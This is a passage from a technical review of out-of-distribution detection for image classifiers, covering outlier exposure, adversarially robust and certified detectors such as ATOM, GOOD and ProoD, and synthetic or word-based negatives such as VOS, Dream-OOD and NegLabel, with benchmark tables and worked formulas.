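| None | – | 52.7% | 83.8% | 75.7% | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| House numbers | 0.03% | 54.3% | 76.5% | 92.0% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
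| OpenImages | 3.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 54.1% |
| Tiny Images | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.1% | 26.1% |

The network trained with house numbers as outliers rejected new house numbers almost perfectly but improved little on other unfamiliar inputs. Training with broad collections of photographs as outliers improved rejection of nearly all unfamiliar inputs, including noise and faces. The OpenImages network also had more varied versions of its training photographs, but that explains little of the difference, because a network trained with such versions and no outliers still accepted half of the classrooms and three quarters of the faces.

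When CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset, CIFAR-100 is the hardest test because its photographs look similar and show similar things. Exposure to OpenImages reduced the FPR95 on this test by only a few points. When CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 unfamiliar, exposure to OpenImages raised the FPR95 from 80.6% to 84.6%.

The much better result with Tiny Images calls for caution because the training outliers were probably unusually similar to this test set. Both CIFAR sets are subsets of Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves, but the remaining millions come from the same source and presumably include many other pictures of the same objects. The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it, after others found offensive images in it.

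Outliers that resemble the familiar images are useful only if the remaining differences are in content. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if a program shrinks the outliers and the familiar images by different methods, the network can learn to recognise the resizing. It then separates the training sets perfectly but fails on new outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises the same objection to outliers from another data set in general, because networks tend to overfit to differences between data sets. According to *RODEO* (2025), the results of outlier exposure depend heavily on how far the outliers are from the familiar data.

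### Rankings against methods without outliers

A fair comparison of detection methods requires training outliers and test outliers from different classes. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark did not ensure this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap turned the task into ordinary supervised classification, since a network could learn the test outliers as one more class. For the CIFAR tests in version 1.5, they took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, removed 203 related to CIFAR, and used the remaining 597 for the training outliers.

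They also divided the test outliers into near ones, which are hard to tell from the familiar images, and far ones, such as digits and textures for CIFAR. The table gives the AUROC for both. Its last column shows a strong method that uses no outliers for each set. These methods are LogitNorm and G-ODIN, which change the training, and ASH, which prunes the activations of a trained network.

| Familiar inputs | Near: baseline | Near: outlier exposure | Far: baseline | Far: outlier exposure | Far: strong method without outliers |
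|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.939 |

Outlier exposure did best on near outliers. On both CIFAR sets it also beat three other methods that train on outliers, two of them newer. On far outliers, methods trained without outliers did better, and on the 200 ImageNet classes outlier exposure did worse than the softmax baseline.

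Far outliers are easier to detect, but Zhang and colleagues explain that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. Their CIFAR-100 networks trained on outliers from ImageNet classes, and one of the two near test sets, Tiny ImageNet, consists of other ImageNet classes. The benchmark prevents overlap between classes but not between sources, so some of the lead on near outliers may come from recognising the source of the images. For the full 1,000-class ImageNet, they tested no method that trains on outliers, because they could hardly find training images that did not overlap with the test outliers.

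More recent comparisons have not settled the ranking. *RankOOD* (2025) compares a new method based on class rankings with other methods, some of which train on outliers. It reports that the new method did best on near outliers and ranked in the top three on far outliers for two of three data sets. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares a new variant with eight methods based on outlier exposure and several that work on an already trained classifier. Its tests for CIFAR-10 use only textures and scenes, which are far outliers. They include a set of resized scenes that Zhang and colleagues had excluded because visible artefacts make them trivial to detect. A high score on that set is weak evidence of performance on near outliers, where training on real negatives had looked most worthwhile.

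Outlier exposure can also reduce a network's accuracy on its main task when conditions change. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on ordinary familiar images by less than one percentage point. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with the same 597 classes of outliers became better at detecting unfamiliar classes on most benchmarks, though not on handwritten digits. But its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes that came from a different source or were taken under different conditions. The paper attributes this drop to the training itself, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a large set of inputs. Some images it should classify evidently resemble those inputs.

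## 2019 to 2026: unfamiliar inputs altered to look familiar

Outlier exposure teaches a network to reject many photographs of unfamiliar things, but an attacker can alter such a photograph before submitting it. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a traffic-sign system whose detector rejects a picture of a mailbox. After a slight change to the pixels, the detector accepts the picture and the classifier reads it as a speed limit of 70.

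The mailbox belongs to no valid class before or after the change, so a detector should still reject it. In principle, this is easier than defending against alterations to inputs from valid classes, because no tiny change turns a mailbox into a traffic sign. A detector could therefore reject everything close to a mailbox without rejecting any signs.

### Confidence far from the data

Adding negatives cannot fully solve the problem for ordinary networks because of how they behave far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks by multiplying an input $x$ by an increasingly large number $\alpha$.

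Once we know which ReLU units output zero, only weighted sums remain, so each logit is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within one region the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never enters it again. Since there are only finitely many, $\alpha x$ must eventually reach a region that it never leaves. From there on,

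$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ rises linearly relative to the others, so its softmax probability approaches 1. Suppose two classes have logits of $0.5\alpha + 2$ and $0.3\alpha + 5$. The second class has the larger logit until $\alpha = 15$. At $\alpha = 50$, the first class's logit is larger by 7, which gives it a probability of 0.999.

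The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this requirement very weak, since a normally trained network is unlikely to break it by chance. The theorem also excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly, but a random direction is practically never one of these.

The proof depends only on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, so it still applies after training on negatives. Suppose the negatives extend to $\alpha = 100$ and the network gives an almost even split on all of them. If the slopes of two logits still differ by 0.001, one logit exceeds the other by about 7 at $\alpha = 7{,}000$. Preventing this would require exactly equal slopes in every outer region, and Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce that. Dividing all logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only changes the $\alpha$ at which confidence becomes high.

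Pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also tested how much of the effect remains in valid images. They scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they moved every pixel back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

### Training on the worst version of each negative

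In 2014, a network trained on noise rejected new noise but failed after one gradient step. Hein and colleagues addressed this by training on the worst image within a small region around each noise image. For a familiar input $x$ of class $y$ and a noise image $z$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \max_k\ \log p_k(u)$$

The program searches for the image $u$ by taking 40 gradient steps that raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then adjusts the weights to lower the network's confidence on $u$. Half of the noise images contain random pixels, and half contain the shuffled pixels of training images. The program blurs both kinds and stretches their contrast.

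The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks. All figures except the test error are AUROCs. The attack on the noise used 200 steps, five times as many as in training.

| Training | Test error | New noise | Altered noise | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negatives | 8.87% | 0.827 | 0.035 | 0.850 | 0.856 |
| Noise | 8.87% | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.978 | 0.850 |
| Worst-case noise | 8.44% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.852 |

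An AUROC of 0.032 means the network was nearly always more confident on the altered noise than on real photographs of the valid classes. Worst-case training removed this weakness without raising the test error. It also helped the network reject house numbers, but barely more than plain noise did, and neither kind of noise helped with CIFAR-100. Searching around each negative covers only inputs near the noise, so it misses photographs that lie elsewhere.

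The theorem still held for the new network, but Hein and colleagues had to multiply noise by a median factor of 45.3, instead of 8.1, before the network reached 99.9% confidence. After they returned the pixels to the valid range, the network's confidence stayed above 95% on only 3.4% of these images. For a house-number network trained the same way, the share was still 50.2%.

### Choosing informative negatives

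Chen and colleagues applied worst-case training to photographs. Most random photographs are easy to reject and teach the network little, so they selected harder ones before each pass through the training data. For CIFAR-10, their method, ATOM, works as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 random pictures from Tiny Images.
2. Sort them by the current network's output for a rejection class, lowest first.
3. Skip the first 50,000 and keep the next 100,000.
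4. Train on these as negatives, using a gradient search to make half of each batch as hard to reject as possible.

Step 3 skips the hardest pictures because Tiny Images contains many of the same things as CIFAR-10. A picture that the network confidently classifies as a frog may well show a frog. Skipping none worked best with outliers from ImageNet, which had far fewer near-duplicates. Chen and colleagues trace selecting hard examples to face detection, where designers collected false alarms as negatives.

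The next table gives the FPR95 averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. "Damaged" images have ordinary faults rather than deliberate changes. The testers made 75 damaged versions of each image and used the one that the detector was least likely to reject.

| Training for CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | Altered by an attacker | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 56.3% |
| Random outliers, worst-case | 2.7% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
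| Selected outliers, no worst case | 1.9% | 99.9% | 30.6% |
| ATOM (selected, worst-case) | 1.7% | 20.6% | 25.3% |

Outlier exposure rejected almost all unaltered unfamiliar images but almost none of the altered ones. Selecting harder outliers did not by itself help against the attack, but combining it with worst-case training more than halved the share of attacks that succeeded. ATOM's result on damaged images is evidence that it generalises more widely, since it had not trained on any.

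### Stronger attacks on the same networks

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retested the published ATOM networks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* and found them much less robust than first reported. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 0.889 under attack. In the retest, changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, a third of the size the networks had been trained to withstand, reduced AUROC from 0.996 to 0.086 on house numbers and from 0.937 to 0.144 on CIFAR-100.

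The original attack probably missed changes that make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Worst-case training makes a network's output almost constant around the outliers, so the gradient can be exactly zero, and a search that follows the gradient cannot start. Meinke and colleagues started from several points, including a greyer version of the image, and added a search that needs no gradients.

Another weakness of some earlier tests, according to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), was that they attacked the classifier instead of the detector, so the altered images were not designed to get past the detector. The paper reports direct attacks on detectors and concludes that robust detection was still far from solved.

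### Adding density models

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, proved limits on the confidence near an input by adding two density models to the classifier, $p(x)$ for familiar inputs and $q(x)$ for outliers. If $s_k(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, the system's output is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,s_k(x) + \lambda\, q(x)/K}{p(x) + \lambda\, q(x)}$$

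Each density is a mixture of 100 bell curves. Training keeps the curves for outliers at least twice as wide as those for familiar inputs. Far from the data, both densities are tiny, but the wider curves shrink more slowly, so the outlier density $q(x)$ becomes much larger than the other and every class probability approaches $1/K$. This changes the model itself, which Hein and colleagues had proved necessary.

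The same formula limits the confidence around an input. An attacker who can move the input by at most $R$ can get at most $R$ closer to each familiar centre and $R$ further from each outlier centre. Suppose there is one familiar curve with a width of 1 and one outlier curve with a width of 2, both centred on 0. For an input at 6 and $R = 1$, the familiar density is at most its value at 5, or 0.0000015, and the outlier density is at least its value at 7, or 0.00044. With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, no class can get more than 10.3%, whatever the classifier outputs.

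Meinke and Hein tested networks on uniform noise before and after an attack altered it to look familiar. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.988 for the original noise and 0.000 for the altered noise, while their system had 1.000 for both. Their system's test error was 5.8%, compared with 4.7% for outlier exposure and 5.6% for ordinary training.

However, bell curves over pixels are too crude to distinguish one kind of photograph from another. In a later test with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, an attack lowered the system's AUROC from 0.930 to 0.233, and the formula gave no useful guarantee.

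### Bounding the classifier's confidence

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports that later test and introduces its own method, GOOD, which works for photographs. GOOD uses interval bound propagation, the technique behind the certified rejection classes, to compute an upper bound on the difference between any two logits within a region around an outlier. Training then lowers this bound. If the bound is small enough, all logits stay nearly equal throughout the region, so no class can get a high probability there.

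On house numbers, GOOD gave strong guarantees without reducing accuracy. Its AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.997 with unaltered photographs, and was guaranteed to be at least 0.981 if each pixel of a photograph changed by up to 0.03. An attack of that size lowered the AUROC of outlier exposure from 1.000 to 0.625. GOOD classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly, compared with 95.5% for outlier exposure.

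A digit network trained with GOOD was also good at rejecting letters, which the digit readers of the 1990s had failed to do. Although its negative examples were photographs from Tiny Images, its average confidence on letters was only 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure, and its AUROC for separating digits from letters was 0.990. However, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.538, and the proven lower bound under such attacks was only 0.033.

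CIFAR-10 was harder because some outliers showed things from its own classes. To keep confidence low around those pictures, the network also had to lower its confidence on familiar ones, and its AUROC for unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell to 0.700, compared with 0.924 for outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the bound only to the 80% of outliers in each batch for which it was already lowest. This raised the AUROC to 0.856, with a guarantee of 0.423. Accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 90.7% for outlier exposure in the same kind of network. Deeper networks reach about 95% accuracy, but the computed ranges become too wide in them to be useful.

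### A separate network for the bound

Meinke and colleagues avoided the limit on depth by dividing the work between two networks. In their system, ProoD, a small discriminator outputs the probability $d(x)$ that an input is familiar, while a deep classifier outputs the class probabilities $s_k(x)$. The system combines them as

$$p_k(x) = d(x)\,s_k(x) + \frac{1-d(x)}{K}$$

The attacker may have fooled the classifier completely, but $s_k(x)$ still cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place gives

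$$p_k(x) \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,d(x)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the discriminator, so it is enough to find the largest value of $d$ over the inputs the attacker can reach. Interval bound propagation gives an upper limit for the discriminator's raw output $g(x)$, which gives an upper limit for $d$ because $d(x) = 1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$ increases with $g(x)$.

For example, suppose the discriminator has a single hidden unit, whose output can range from 0.4 to 1.0 when an attacker changes the input. If $g$ is 1 minus 8 times this output, $g$ is at most 1 − 8 × 0.4 = −2.2. The discriminator's output is then at most 0.10, and with ten classes no class can get a probability above 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19.

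The discriminator trains first, with a loss that uses $g(x)$ for familiar images and the upper limit of $g$ for outliers. It then stays fixed while the classifier trains by outlier exposure through the combined formula.

The weights of the discriminator's last layer are always negative, as in the example, and this also solves the problem far from the data. ReLU outputs are never negative and change linearly along a ray that stays in one region, so none can fall forever. If at least one keeps growing, $g$ falls without limit, $d$ approaches 0 and the probability of every class approaches $1/K$. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which no unit grows and found none.

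The next table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks trained with outliers from OpenImages. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01. "Proved" is a guaranteed lower bound on the AUROC under any attack of this size. Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM and GOOD for this comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers: unaltered | Attacked | Proved | Classrooms: unaltered | Attacked | Proved |
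|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | – | 1.000 | 0.027 | – |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 0.944 | 0.241 | – | 0.798 | 0.201 | – |
| GOOD, 80% | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 | 0.974 | 0.936 | 0.706 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.583 |

ProoD classified images as accurately as outlier exposure and was equally good at detecting unfamiliar images that had not been altered. Under attack, it kept an AUROC above 0.5 in cases where outlier exposure's fell to practically zero. GOOD resisted the attacks better, but its classification accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower. In a test with larger photographs, where nine kinds of animals were familiar and flowers were unfamiliar, ProoD's AUROC was 0.969 on unaltered images and at least 0.575 under any attack. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, its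 guaranteed AUROC was only 0.197.

At the usual threshold, though, which accepts 95% of familiar images, the guarantee has no practical value. ProoD accepted 9.1% of unaltered house numbers and 100% of altered ones. An AUROC of 0.54 means a typical altered house number gets a higher confidence than nearly half of the familiar images. A threshold high enough to stop most attacks would therefore also reject a large share of familiar images. Meinke and colleagues found that no existing method gave a useful guarantee at the 95% threshold.

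The proof also applies only to the region around a given image. A user can compute the limit for any new image, but whether the limit is low depends on what the discriminator has learned from its training outliers. The limits were low even for the house numbers and classrooms, which were not among those outliers. But an attacker who can submit any picture can search for one that the discriminator already accepts.

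### Robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests confirm that a detector's performance on unaltered images is a poor predictor of its performance under attack. *RODEO* scores CIFAR-10 detectors from 0 to 100, before and after an attack of up to 1,000 gradient steps. ATOM's score on photographs of places fell from 98.7 to 5.6, and its average under attack across all test sets was 5.1. RODEO's method fell from 96.2 to 70.2 on places and averaged 69.5 under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images more closely resemble CIFAR-10's, it fell from 85.1 to 46.3.

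*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes the robustness of detectors as insufficiently explored. It criticises other studies for using only one kind of gradient attack, and averages its own results over five attacks and one test without an attack. *TriScore* (2026) averages over ten attacks, some of which need only the network's outputs. Using more attacks makes a test harder, but averaging the results can hide a failure, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 in five conditions and 0.10 in the sixth would average 0.77. Bitterwolf and colleagues had instead used the result of the most successful attack on each image.

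Some work on guarantees has moved to smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and uses the results to calculate how far the input can be altered before the overall result could change. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) removes the noise with an image generator before classifying, so it can use an ordinary network. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) also builds on smoothing.

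Detectors without such protection can fail completely. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests a CIFAR-10 detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. The detector caught every altered image when the attack was not designed to evade it, and none when the attack also minimised the feature distance. A second detector, fitted to data the attacker had not used, failed in the same way. The attacker therefore needs to know that the detector measures feature distance, but does not need its parameters.

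## 2022 to 2026: generated outliers and negative labels

Outlier exposure requires someone to find a large collection of outliers and clean it so that it contains none of the valid classes. For some tasks, such as reading medical scans, no collection may resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. Since 2022, researchers have looked for substitutes. Some methods sample negatives from the network's own features, while others generate them with an image model, take them from the backgrounds of training images, or use words instead of images. Several of these methods start from a model pretrained on a huge number of images, so the model may have already seen a test class that is not on the list of valid classes.

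### Unlikely points among the features

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate negatives as lists of features instead of images. There are far fewer features than pixels, which makes them easier to model. VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, repeats these steps throughout training:

1. It stores the features of 1,000 recent training examples of each class.
2. It fits a multidimensional bell curve to each class. Each curve has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together.
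3. It draws 10,000 random points from each curve and keeps the least likely one.
4. It feeds these points into the output layer as negatives, alongside the real examples.

The points it keeps are only just outside the class. With 512 independent features, a typical draw lies about 22.6 (√512) standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 25.3 away.

VOS separates the real features from the synthetic ones by their energy, which it computes from the logits $z_k$:

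$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

With two classes and logits of 5 and 1, the energy is −5.02. With logits of −1 and −5, it is 0.98. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.98 in both cases. Energy preserves the difference in the logits' absolute size, as the raw scores of Denker and Burges did.

A small extra network $\phi$ turns the energy into a single number, and the loss for a real example $x$ and a synthetic point $v$ is

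$$-\log \sigma\big(-\phi(E(x))\big) - \log \sigma\big(\phi(E(v))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Training therefore pushes $\phi$ down for real examples and up for synthetic points.

The main tests used object detectors, which find and name several objects in one photograph. The next table compares different negative examples for training a detector that recognizes 20 kinds of object. The detector was tested on unfamiliar objects from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

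| Negatives used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score only) | 0.837 |
| Random image regions with no labelled object | 0.660 |
| Regions that the detector considers most likely to be background | 0.773 |
| Images from a generative network | 0.837 |
| Random noise in place of features | 0.860 |
| VOS | 0.887 |
| Real photographs, with outlier exposure | 0.902 |

VOS performed almost as well as training on real outliers without using any outside data, although plain noise achieved nearly half of its gain. At the usual threshold, VOS accepted 47.5% of the unfamiliar objects, compared with 56.9% for the energy score alone. When Du and colleagues put the synthetic points in a rejection class instead, the detector accepted 65.3% and became worse at finding familiar objects, which they attribute to the extra class making classification harder. The gap between the two methods was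 smaller on a set of road scenes, where the rejection class accepted 53.0% and VOS accepted 44.3%.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.9%, compared with 33.0% for the energy score, and accuracy stayed almost the same.

The synthetic points cover only the edges of each class. VOS therefore treats an unfamiliar input as a real example if its features land in the middle of a class, as those of many Devanagari characters did among the digits. The synthetic points can do little to correct this because they enter the network after its earlier layers have reduced the image to features. Real outliers pass through those layers and can change what the layers learn.

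### Outlier images from a diffusion model

Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make outlier images in *Dream the Impossible*. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a text. It uses part of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, to turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then generates a picture to fit the embedding.

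The obvious approach is to ask for pictures of other things. With 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar set, the team generated outliers from the names of the other 900. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.878, which is lower than the 0.900 of the softmax baseline with no outliers at all. Negatives near the edge of a class are more useful, but it is hard to describe such pictures in words. Their method, Dream-OOD, therefore uses embeddings that correspond to no particular word:

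1. It trains an image network so that the features of each training image point in the same direction as the embedding of its class name.
2. It picks training images whose features lie far from those of other images, since these are probably at the edge of the data.
3. It adds random noise to their features several times and keeps the result farthest from the training images.
4. It gives this result to Stable Diffusion in place of the embedding of a class name.

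With little noise, the pictures still resemble the original class, such as jellyfish or ladybirds. With more noise, they start to look like something else, and eventually they become too different to help. The team generated 100,000 pictures in about ten hours and trained a classifier on them with the loss from VOS.

The table shows the FPR95 for the 100 ImageNet classes. Energy, nearest neighbours and ReAct use no negatives. ReAct limits unusually large activations before it computes the score.

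| Method | Plants | Places | SUN (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 32.5% | 50.8% | 47.6% | 63.8% | 48.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.7% | 65.8% | 58.1% | 12.9% | 41.4% |
| ReAct | 22.4% | 45.1% | 37.9% | 59.3% | 41.2% |
| VOS | 43.0% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 66.1% | 49.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 24.1% | 39.9% | 36.9% | 54.0% | 38.8% |

On these larger photographs, VOS was no better than the energy score, and Dream-OOD beat ReAct, which needs no extra pictures, by only 2.4 points on average. Dream-OOD accepted more than half of the textures, while a simple method based on distance to the nearest training images accepted 13%. The generated pictures start from the embeddings of object names, so they presumably show mostly objects and scenes and represent bare textures poorly.

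Du and colleagues also compared generated with real outliers on CIFAR-100. The 100,000 generated images gave an FPR95 of 40.3% and an AUROC of 0.902, while 300,000 real ones gave 54.3% and 0.913. Each kind did better on one measure, so this comparison doesn't show which is better overall.

The average on CIFAR-100 also hides a large difference between test sets. Dream-OOD accepted only 1.1% of the images in iSUN but 70.9% of those in Places365. Both sets show scenes, so content probably does not explain the gap. Stable Diffusion generates large images that must be shrunk before a CIFAR-100 network can use them, and the network may have learned to recognise traces of the shrinking. Bitterwolf and colleagues had warned of the same problem with real outliers.

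Dream-OOD does not require a collected set of outlier images, but it generates its outliers with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion captioned images. These almost certainly include plants, rooms and textures like those in the tests. The only outliers used to train the classifier are generated ones, but nothing in the method prevents them from depicting a test class.

### Backgrounds as negatives

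In 2023 Miyai and colleagues developed LoCoOp, which adapts CLIP to a task with only a few labelled images per class. It uses the backgrounds of those images, such as the grass, sofa or street in a photograph of a dog, as negative examples. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the most similar. LoCoOp leaves CLIP unchanged and learns only a small set of numbers that replace the words "a photo of a".

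Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, describe how LoCoOp chooses its negatives. CLIP also produces an embedding for each small patch of the image. LoCoOp ranks all class names by their similarity to a patch, and treats the patch as background if the correct class is not among the top $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 200 and "dog" comes 350th for a patch of grass, that patch is a negative. The loss for the set $B$ of background patches is

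$$L = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} H(p_j), \qquad H(p_j) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{j,k} \log p_{j,k}$$

where $p_{j,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ for patch $j$. The entropy $H$ is largest for an even split, so LoCoOp has the same aim as outlier exposure with a uniform target. It gains negatives from images that the designer already has, and adds no parameters for them.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the idea to ordinary image classifiers. They observe that unfamiliar images often share their backgrounds with familiar ones. Branches and flowers surround birds and butterflies, for example, and also appear in pictures of nature with no animal in them. Their method runs the trained classifier on the features at each position in the image, and treats a position as background if the correct class gets a probability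 below 0.1 for CIFAR-10, or 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Further training then penalises long feature vectors $z$ at these positions:

$$\max\big(\lVert z \rVert - \mu,\ 0\big)$$

With $\mu = 2$, a background vector of length 7 has a penalty of 5 and one of length 1.5 has none. Dhamija and colleagues had shortened the features of negatives in a similar way in 2018, but used separate images. When Ye and colleagues tested their method with ImageNet classes, the features of real unfamiliar images also became much shorter, although the network had not trained on any such images. They report better detection than earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

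Li and colleagues keep LoCoOp's rule for choosing background patches but give the patches different weights. Dogs often appear on grass, so a network can come to treat grass as evidence for a dog, whereas an aeroplane rarely appears behind one. Their method measures how strongly each patch is connected to the whole image in CLIP's attention, the mechanism by which the model combines information from different patches. If $r_i$ is this connection, $p$ the probability of the correct class and $\eta$ a constant, the weight is

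$$w_i = \sigma(\eta\, p\, r_i)$$

With $\eta = 10$ and $p = 0.8$, a patch with $r_i = 0.3$ has a weight of 0.92, and one with $r_i = 0.01$ has a weight of 0.52. For any positive $\eta$, the weights stay between 0.5 and 1, so the most important patch counts less than twice as much as the least important.

The method also corrects for parts of the foreground that resemble another class, such as a husky's ears, which look like a wolf's. It finds the classes most easily confused with the correct one and the patches most similar to them. It then trains the model to favor neither the correct class nor the similar one on those patches. Li and colleagues report that these changes improved existing background methods on several benchmarks.

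All three methods use a model to decide what is background, so their negatives can have the wrong label, unlike the false alarms used to train face detectors. Any part of the dog that the model fails to recognise becomes a negative. A cat sitting next to the dog may also become one, even if "cat" is a valid class, especially under the rule that uses only the probability of the correct class. *VOS* reports that using random regions without a labelled object as negatives lowered the AUROC from 0.837 to 0.660, and that choosing the regions most likely to be background recovered only part of the loss.

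Even perfectly chosen backgrounds do not show a new animal in the middle of the picture, so they should help most with scenes and textures. These make up three of the four ImageNet test sets that Ye and colleagues used. Ye and colleagues first trained their networks on the familiar classes alone, whereas LoCoOp starts from CLIP, whose training data probably included most of the test classes.

### Words as rejection classes

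CLIP can take new classes without further training because each class is only a phrase. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to add 10,000 rejection classes. Its method, NegLabel, selects the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database, that are least similar to the valid classes. It computes each word's similarity to every valid class name, ignores the highest 5% of these scores and takes the next highest as the word's score. It then keeps the 10,000 words with the lowest scores. Ignoring the top 5% prevents one unusual class name from excluding many useful words.

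Let $s_i$ be the similarity between an image and valid class $i$, and $n_j$ its similarity to negative word $j$. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

This score is a softmax over all the words, summed over the valid classes, and the system rejects an image if its score is low. CLIP's similarities are typically around 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one, so without dividing by $\tau = 0.01$ the softmax would be nearly uniform.

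For example, suppose the valid classes are "cat" and "dog" and the only negative words are "crockery" and "weather". A photograph of a teapot has similarities of 0.20, 0.16, 0.27 and 0.12 to the four words. A softmax over the two valid classes would give "cat" 0.98. The score is

$$S = \frac{e^{20} + e^{16}}{e^{20} + e^{16} + e^{27} + e^{12}} \approx 0.0009$$

so the system rejects the image. "Crockery" does not name a teapot exactly, but it fits better than "cat". If the closest negative word had a similarity of only 0.18, the score would be 0.88, and the system might accept the teapot.

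Many poor matches can also add up. Together, 10,000 words with a similarity of 0.10 count as much as one word with a similarity of 0.19, which could lead the system to reject a familiar image that matches its class only weakly. Jiang and colleagues therefore split the words into 100 groups, compute a score with each group and average the results. Each group then has only 100 such words, which together count as much as one word with a similarity of 0.15.

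The NegLabel tests used all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar set. The table gives the average FPR95 over one set of plant images, two of scenes and one of textures.

| Negative words | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (softmax over the valid classes) | 43.9% |
| 10,000 at random | 34.7% |
| 1,000 selected | 36.1% |
| 10,000 selected | 25.4% |
| 20,000 selected | 26.6% |
| 50,000 selected | 31.7% |

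Random words already achieved half of the gain. Jiang and colleagues count matches to explain why more words help. If a familiar image matches any given negative word with a probability of 1% and an unfamiliar image with 2%, the expected counts for 100 words are 1 and 2, and chance can easily reverse their order. For 10,000 words, the expected counts are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only 10 and 14. The calculation assumes that the words are independent and equally informative. In practice, a longer list has to include words closer to the valid classes, which is why the results get worse beyond 10,000 words.

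The results also varied with the test set. NegLabel accepted 1.9% of the plants but 35.6% of the images in Places and 43.6% of the textures. WordNet contains many plant names, so the list may well include some of the test species or their relatives, but there are fewer words for how a surface looks.

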